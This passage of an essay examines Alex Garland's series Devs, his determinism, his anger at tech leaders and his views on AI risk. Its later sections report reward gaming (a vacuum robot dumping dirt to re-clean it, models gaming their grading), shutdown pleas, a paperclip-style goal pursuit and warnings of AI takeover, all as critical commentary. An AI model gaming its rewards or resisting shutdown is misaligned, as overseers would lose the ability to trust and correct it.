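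Aaronson also thought that bringing in many worlds undermined the premise. One of his readers replied that the contradiction was the point, because it torments Forest. Aaronson accepted that the plot acknowledges the problem but said it never resolves it, since branches would split off constantly and there would be astronomically many Amayas, some of whom might not be Amaya at all. He suggested that the writers should have called their machine a "hypertronium ubercomputer" and not used the word "quantum".

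Gardner (2020) was much kinder in *Cracking the quantum code*, a review for Physics World. She praised the opening breakfast conversation about quantum cryptography for sounding like scientists talking, and thought Garland had improved a lot since the dubious physics of *Sunshine*. He had consulted several experts and visited Google's quantum laboratory with Sonoya Mizuno, who plays Lily. Her one complaint was that the laboratory's bathroom hangs in a vacuum and has no visible plumbing. She and Aaronson don't really contradict each other, because the characters are fairly convincing as scientists even though nobody could build what they are working on.

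### Garland on free will

Garland agrees with Forest about free will. He told Fridman that his position is "deterministic, no free will", though he added that he is a layman. He says he can never find where free will is supposed to be. He told Den of Geek that quantum randomness doesn't provide it, because if a dice roll settles what you do, you still haven't decided anything. He thinks we feel free because our brains can't keep up with a deterministic universe, so it constantly surprises us and we seem to make snap decisions.

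Garland also told Engadget that a quantum computer that modelled reality well enough could prove whether the universe is deterministic. This is doubtful. Neal Tognazzini, a philosopher at Western Washington University, pointed out in The Ringer that many of his colleagues reject determinism but still think the future already exists, as distant places do. If they are right, a machine might accurately show us a future that includes choices people will make freely.

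Garland doesn't find any of this depressing, since people without free will still enjoy cheeseburgers and going to the movies. He does think it should change how we treat criminals. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Alex Garland on Devs, Free Will, and Science Fiction Television* (2020), he used the example of a fifteen-year-old boy with a knife, as he did when defending Ava. Punishing the boy makes little sense if he didn't choose what he did, but we can still try to rehabilitate him so that he doesn't do it again. Garland admitted that nobody wants to let Hitler off in the same way.

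He didn't say why not, and determinism doesn't supply a reason, since Hitler's actions would have been as inevitable as the boy's. Garland also finds it very hard to forgive the people who inspired Forest.

### The Jesus role

Garland has given two accounts of where *Devs* came from. *Alex Garland's new sci-fi series 'Devs' aims to mix quantum mechanics* (Hart, 2020) reports him saying that he started by trying to understand quantum mechanics. In 2025 he told Film Stories that the series came out of his dismay at tech leaders. He had come across people in technology who took their enormous wealth as proof of how clever they were, and who held what he called religious-type theories of the universe, such as the theory that we live in a simulation. He said these theories put them "in the Jesus role". He thought this was narcissistic, and that only people who knew very little about the history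 of religion could fall for it.

Both accounts are probably true, because he was already saying milder versions of the second in 2020. He told Fridman that some rich people are just lucky or good at business, but that money and power can start to feel like "evidence of virtue". People convinced of their own virtue stop listening to others, and he thinks that tends to drive them mad. He compared product launches to church services and complained that the public treats entrepreneurs as geniuses. Lyndon makes the same complaint about Forest. Stewart attacks Forest for trying to control the world while knowing nothing of its past, and Katie mistakes a Philip Larkin poem for Shakespeare. Forest reveals that the "v" in Devs is a Roman "u", which makes the machine's real name *Deus*, or God, and he calls this a private joke.

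Garland told Fridman that he doesn't think we live in a simulation. He objects to how well the idea suits the people who hold it, since a universe made by a programmer would make programmers important. But the idea is more respectable than he makes it sound, and philosophers including David Chalmers take it seriously.

Garland distinguishes technology companies from science, which he loves. He told Film Stories that *Devs* also came out of his admiration for scientists such as David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, and that Deutsch is a pleasure to listen to whether or not you agree with him. Deutsch is a leading defender of many worlds, the theory that Forest fires Lyndon for siding with.

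Forest is not a very good example of the people Garland was angry with. Garland cast Nick Offerman, a comic actor, as Forest because he saw something kind and melancholy in him, and told Hart that money and prestige no longer mean anything to Forest. Forest got his religion from losing a child, while the tech leaders Garland describes got theirs from being rich. This makes Forest a better character but weakens the satire, because he is difficult to despise.

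Sebastián-Martín found a similar problem in the way the series looks. It presents Devs as a cult, but its long, beautiful shots of the golden laboratory and churchlike music encourage viewers to revere the place as the staff do, and the false prophet gets into heaven at the end. This criticism seems right, although viewers who never felt the machine's attraction would struggle to understand why clever people obey it.

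Most reviews were favourable. James Poniewozik of The New York Times thought the longer form amplified Garland's weaknesses in character and plot as well as his strengths in ideas and atmosphere. The series received four Emmy nominations, all for camerawork, sound and effects.

### After Devs

Garland returned to film with *Men* (2022), a horror film about a widow who rents a house in an English village where all the men have the same face. *Civil War* (2024) follows journalists driving to Washington during a civil war in the United States. He wrote and directed *Warfare* (2025) with Ray Mendoza, an Iraq War veteran, and based it on what Mendoza and other members of his unit remembered of a single day's fighting.

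While preparing *Warfare*, Garland read about an investigator who studied war crimes after American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. As Garland described the findings to Film Stories, nothing in a soldier's past predicts whether he will commit such a crime, but if you put a group of people in a war where those around them die at random, a war crime is almost guaranteed. Garland said this made him optimistic, because it means reasonable surroundings will produce reasonable people. He had made the same argument about the boy with the knife.

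He also wrote *28 Years Later* (2025) for Danny Boyle and its sequel, *The Bone Temple* (2026), for Nia DaCosta. In the story, the virus has cut Britain off from the rest of the world, and the survivors on Holy Island live much as people did in the 1950s or earlier. Garland was thinking about politicians who promise to bring back a past they misremember. This time he handed over the scripts and stayed away from the shoots and editing. Boyle is due to direct a third film if it goes ahead.

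Garland's next film as director is an adaptation of the fantasy video game *Elden Ring*, with Offerman and Mizuno in the cast. *Zendaya to Star in Alex Garland’s Untitled Sci-Fi Film at A24* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that *Elden Ring* was in post-production, with a release date of 3 March 2028. Garland will then write and direct an untitled science fiction film for A24, starring Zendaya, which is to shoot in 2027. *Zendaya Joins 'Civil War' Director Alex Garland for New A24 Sci-Fi Movie* (Elibert, 2026) noted that its plot had not yet been revealed.

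## What has Garland said about the dangers of AI, and does it hold up?

Nearly everything Garland has said about the dangers of AI comes from interviews promoting his work, mainly *Ex Machina* in 2015, *Devs* in 2020, and *Warfare* and *28 Years Later* in 2025. His answers are short, and he rarely had to defend them. In Engadget's 2015 article *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI*, he said he could follow the principles of an argument but didn't really understand what people at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, were doing. He worried that laypeople like him would have to take much of the subject on faith, even though nobody can judge the ethics without understanding it. Still, he has repeated the same few opinions for ten years, and they are specific enough to test.

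### If we can build them, we will

Garland told Scientific American in 2015 that there was no point in debating whether to create sentient machines. He argued that someone will build them unless it is impossible, so we should "deal with the consequences or lack of consequences". He told Motherboard that he thought machines would become sentient, though he couldn't be certain. In The Independent's *Alex Garland's 'Ex Machina'*, he guessed that something like Ava would arrive in his children's lifetime and said he wanted it to happen.

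He likes to compare AI with nuclear technology. *Ex Machina* includes a conversation about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and a song about the Enola Gay, the plane that dropped one on Hiroshima. Garland told Motherboard that AI has the same "latent ability to destroy mankind", and that this doesn't stop us from developing it. Still, he supports nuclear power even though he considers himself green, and he feels much the same way about AI. He could imagine an AI running the British National Health Service and allocating drugs and money well, because it would be free of certain political pressures.

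The nuclear comparison doesn't help his argument much. People did build the bomb once they knew how, but Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 even though it knew how to run them. Cloning, a subject of *Never Let Me Go*, which Garland adapted, is another difficult case for him. Scientists have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but there is no credible report of a cloned person, and many countries forbid human cloning. Even if sentient machines are inevitable, it matters a great deal who builds them and how soon. Garland's determinism doesn't support his argument either, because our debate would help determine whether anyone builds the machine.

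He also separates the question of whether to build AI from the question of what its consequences would be. The two belong together, because consequences that look bad enough are a reason not to build it. Many people still want to debate whether to build it, a debate he would skip. More than 134,000 have signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute published that statement, as well as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that Garland objected to for a different reason.

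### Would a sentient machine have rights?

The letter followed a conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It was dated 11 January and had just over 70 signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction. More than 11,000 people have signed the letter since. Its signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and declared that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

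Garland told Scientific American that he could accept this "provided they're not self-aware". He said a sentient machine would have rights, so "you shouldn't be trying to control them". He was uncomfortable with the idea of one doing our bidding.

Garland was objecting to something the signatories hadn't quite proposed. The letter doesn't mention sentience. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the paper on which the letter is based, treats control largely as the ability to step in and fix a machine that somebody has built wrongly. Murray Shanahan, whose book gave Garland the idea for *Ex Machina*, signed the letter, so he presumably saw no conflict between it and taking machine consciousness seriously. But Garland did notice a real gap, because a rule that machines must do what we want takes no account of what they might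 want, which would matter if they could suffer.

Garland told The Independent that making a conscious machine raises broadly the same ethical questions as having a child. But parents control their children for years, and adults with full rights still have to obey the law, so giving conscious machines rights wouldn't mean that nobody should control them. Rights would rule out particular kinds of control, such as locking Ava in a room and then wiping her memory.

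It is also hard to know which machines would have these rights. Garland complained to Engadget that careless talk about AI would soon have people discussing whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was sentient, and he was sure it wasn't. Yet he told The Independent that we were approaching a point where machines would say "Please don't switch me off" and could want and feel things. A chatbot can easily produce that sentence now, and it might just be a sensible thing to say, as Garland later said about HAL.

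AI companies disagree about what to do in the meantime. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was banning sustained and needless cruelty towards them, though the ban covers only extreme cases and users can still lose their temper. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks AIs are not conscious and don't suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. Suleyman was one of the signatories in 2015, as a co-founder of DeepMind.

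Garland's principle can't settle this dispute, because it only covers how to treat a machine once we know it is sentient. It is also much more radical than Anthropic's policy, which restricts what customers do and leaves the company in control of its models. Suleyman may well be right that teaching models to value their own welfare would make them harder to control. That would be a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that they have no welfare, and if they did suffer, the risk wouldn't justify ignoring it.

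### Why AI doesn't frighten him

In his 2020 interview with Lex Fridman, Garland said he had never shared other people's fear of AI. He said humans are very experienced at creating new life forms, since that is how we all got here. In his view, we have learned what happens when we let someone go unchecked, and we design governments accordingly. We also give each other rules, which some people break, but he said that with a machine "it feels like you could enforce those things".

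He had been less relaxed in 2015. He told Engadget that there were "legitimate reasons to be scared of superintelligence", and that he could see the problem with AIs that controlled drones and decided whom to kill. He pointed out that a human intelligence with the powers of Stalin is also extremely dangerous, and took this as an argument for checks and balances rather than against AI. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had recently given much more alarming warnings. Garland told the Washington Free Beacon that he understood their anxiety but started "from a position of hope and interest".

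The best reply to Garland's comparison of AI to children is his own remark to Scientific American that a sentient AI is "not going to be like a human". Children are like their parents, grow up slowly, and mostly end up about as powerful as everyone else, so we can usually guess what they want and stop them if we have to. We may not be able to do either with a superintelligent machine. Garland took great care not to give the alien in *Annihilation* human motives, and he could have been as careful with this comparison.

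His confidence in enforceable rules is also misplaced, because a machine can follow a rule exactly and still do something nobody wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designer should have asked for a clean floor instead. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but they can't prove that the specification captures what people want. Writing a correct specification is often harder than writing the program. Machines that learn are even harder to check, particularly in surroundings their designers only partly understand.

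Garland knows about this problem. Later in the same conversation he said that HAL was neutral rather than evil, because its only goal is to complete the mission, and called it "a version of the paperclip". He was referring to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only task is to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process. He didn't apply this idea to what he had said about rules twenty minutes earlier.

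*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports warnings of this kind that Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, as the vacuum cleaner does. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. Neither warning depends on the machine hating us or feeling anything. Three years is a very short time, and Christiano may be wrong about it. But Garland's reasons for staying calm don't answer either warning, because he mostly argues that a conscious machine wouldn't be wicked.

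### Who survives?

Garland's most startling remark about AI comes from a Wired interview, Siegel's *Ex Machina’s Director on why A.I. is humanity’s last hope* (2015). He predicted that humans will die on this planet and that AIs, if we manage to create them, will survive "on our behalf", and added, "That's not problematic, it's desirable." In The World's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018), which seems to date from the film's release, he similarly said that AIs might one day be "all of us that survive" and that we need to get on board with that.

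Garland probably meant that if humanity is going to end anyway, it would be good for something we made to carry on, though he sounds as if he is looking forward to our replacement. He had been thinking about the certainty of extinction since *Sunshine*. His hope is reasonable as long as the machines are sentient and don't cause the extinction themselves. If they felt nothing, they could keep our books and run our cities, but nobody would be left to enjoy them.

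By 2020 he seemed to want people to survive too. He told Fridman that space travel excited him more than any other technology, because we will run out of energy and matter if we don't move. He could live with never fully understanding consciousness, but he would find it sad if humans never left the solar system. When Fridman asked about an AI that makes us obsolete, Garland said a future generation might be people, machines or a mixture of both, and that none of these made him anxious. He didn't say what would happen to people if the machines refused to coexist with them.

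### The people who run the companies

"I'm much more distrustful of people than I am of AIs," Garland told Motherboard in 2015. He still holds that view, but he has become far angrier with people.

In 2015 Garland told Scientific American that the big technology companies were like NASA in the 1960s, doing work he desperately wanted done. After a screening of *Ex Machina* for scientists, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested they go out to dinner, and Garland sounded impressed when he told The Independent about it. But he thought the companies should be watched because they were powerful, whether or not they were doing anything wrong. Surveillance bothered him most. Edward Snowden's revelations about American mass surveillance came out while *Ex Machina* was in production, and Garland suspected that the recent run of AI films was about this anxiety rather than AI.

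NASA is an odd comparison for someone worried about unchecked power, because it was a government agency. Congress controlled its budget and cut it heavily from the late 1960s, while nobody had that kind of control over Google.

Five years later he made a different comparison, telling Fridman that Silicon Valley was as greedy as Wall Street in the 1980s, except that the bankers knew they were sharks and dressed like it, while the technology companies hid behind "hipster T-shirts" and cool cafes. He told Quartz that many technology companies had the wealth and power of nation-states and paid hardly any tax. He also worried about social media algorithms that create echo chambers, but he blamed this on the naivety of the people who write them.

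In Uproxx's *Alex Garland On Creating ‘Devs’*, Garland described his general attitude to tech leaders as "something like skepticism", but he hadn't given up on the whole industry. He told Fridman that some people in it were very smart, benign and self-aware, and that others "scare the hell out of me". He had just bought a Tesla, and he was almost sure that Musk had done a very good thing by kicking the other carmakers and the fossil fuel industry in the face. He seems to have minded unaccountable power less when it produced something he wanted.

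In June 2025 he told Film Stories that he had an "intense dislike" of tech companies, their leaders and the way they behave. He thought they had sped up the turn towards nostalgic politics in the West, although he mostly blamed people forgetting what led to two world wars. Two months earlier, in BroBible's *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability*, he had complained about unelected people who had more power than politicians and answered to nobody. He said, in stronger language, that some of them were crazy, but didn't name any. He appears to have made no public comments on the subject after June 2025, including in 2026.

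In Big Issue's *Civil War director Alex Garland on ChatGPT, 28 Years Later*, from April 2024, Garland said he had never tried ChatGPT and didn't know whether you needed an app for it. This makes him a poor guide to what current AI can do, but he doesn't need to have used a chatbot to be angry that nobody elected the man who sells it.

### Art and the tide

When BroBible asked Garland about ChatGPT's new ability to imitate the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, he replied, "It's coming. What are you going to do?" He said singers, writers and filmmakers have always competed by offering different views of the world, and perhaps "a new voice has entered into that realm". He compared AI's arrival to the tide coming in. He was concerned instead about the motives of the people who run the AI companies and what they were careless about.

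This repeats his 2015 argument about sentient machines, and it doesn't fit the rest of his answer. Particular companies decided to build and release these systems, so they are responsible in a way that nobody is responsible for a tide, and he objects to those companies' motives. He also passes over many artists' anger that AI learned by copying their work without permission.

### One danger or two?

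Garland usually talks as if the danger comes from tech leaders rather than AI. He told BroBible that "the problem is not actually AI itself". Similarly, the science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. If he is right, fear of the machines may distract us from the people who own them. But even if the story suits the industry, it could still be true.

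The two dangers are more likely to add to each other. A company focused on profit, run by someone who has stopped listening to other people, is less likely to notice that its model has learned to cheat on its tests, and less likely to delay the release if it does notice. And if engineers learn to make machines obey, those machines will obey their owners. The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted AI to do what "we" want, and Garland might have asked who "we" were. He might have asked the same about his AI in the health service, which could be free of political pressure and still reflect the views of the company that built it, as he thought social media algorithms did.

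Garland has never proposed a specific policy. He came closest in 2015, when he told the Washington Free Beacon that big technology companies "need oversight because they've got so much power", without saying who should provide it or what powers they should have. His scientific advisers were hardly more specific. Shanahan told The Independent that AI was completely unregulated and that he didn't know whether governments, companies or private individuals should own conscious machines, while Adam Rutherford wanted a proper democratic discussion. A film director doesn't have to draft legislation, but Garland's call for oversight is hard to reconcile with his belief that whatever can be built will be built, because an overseer is not much use without the power to stop a company from building something.
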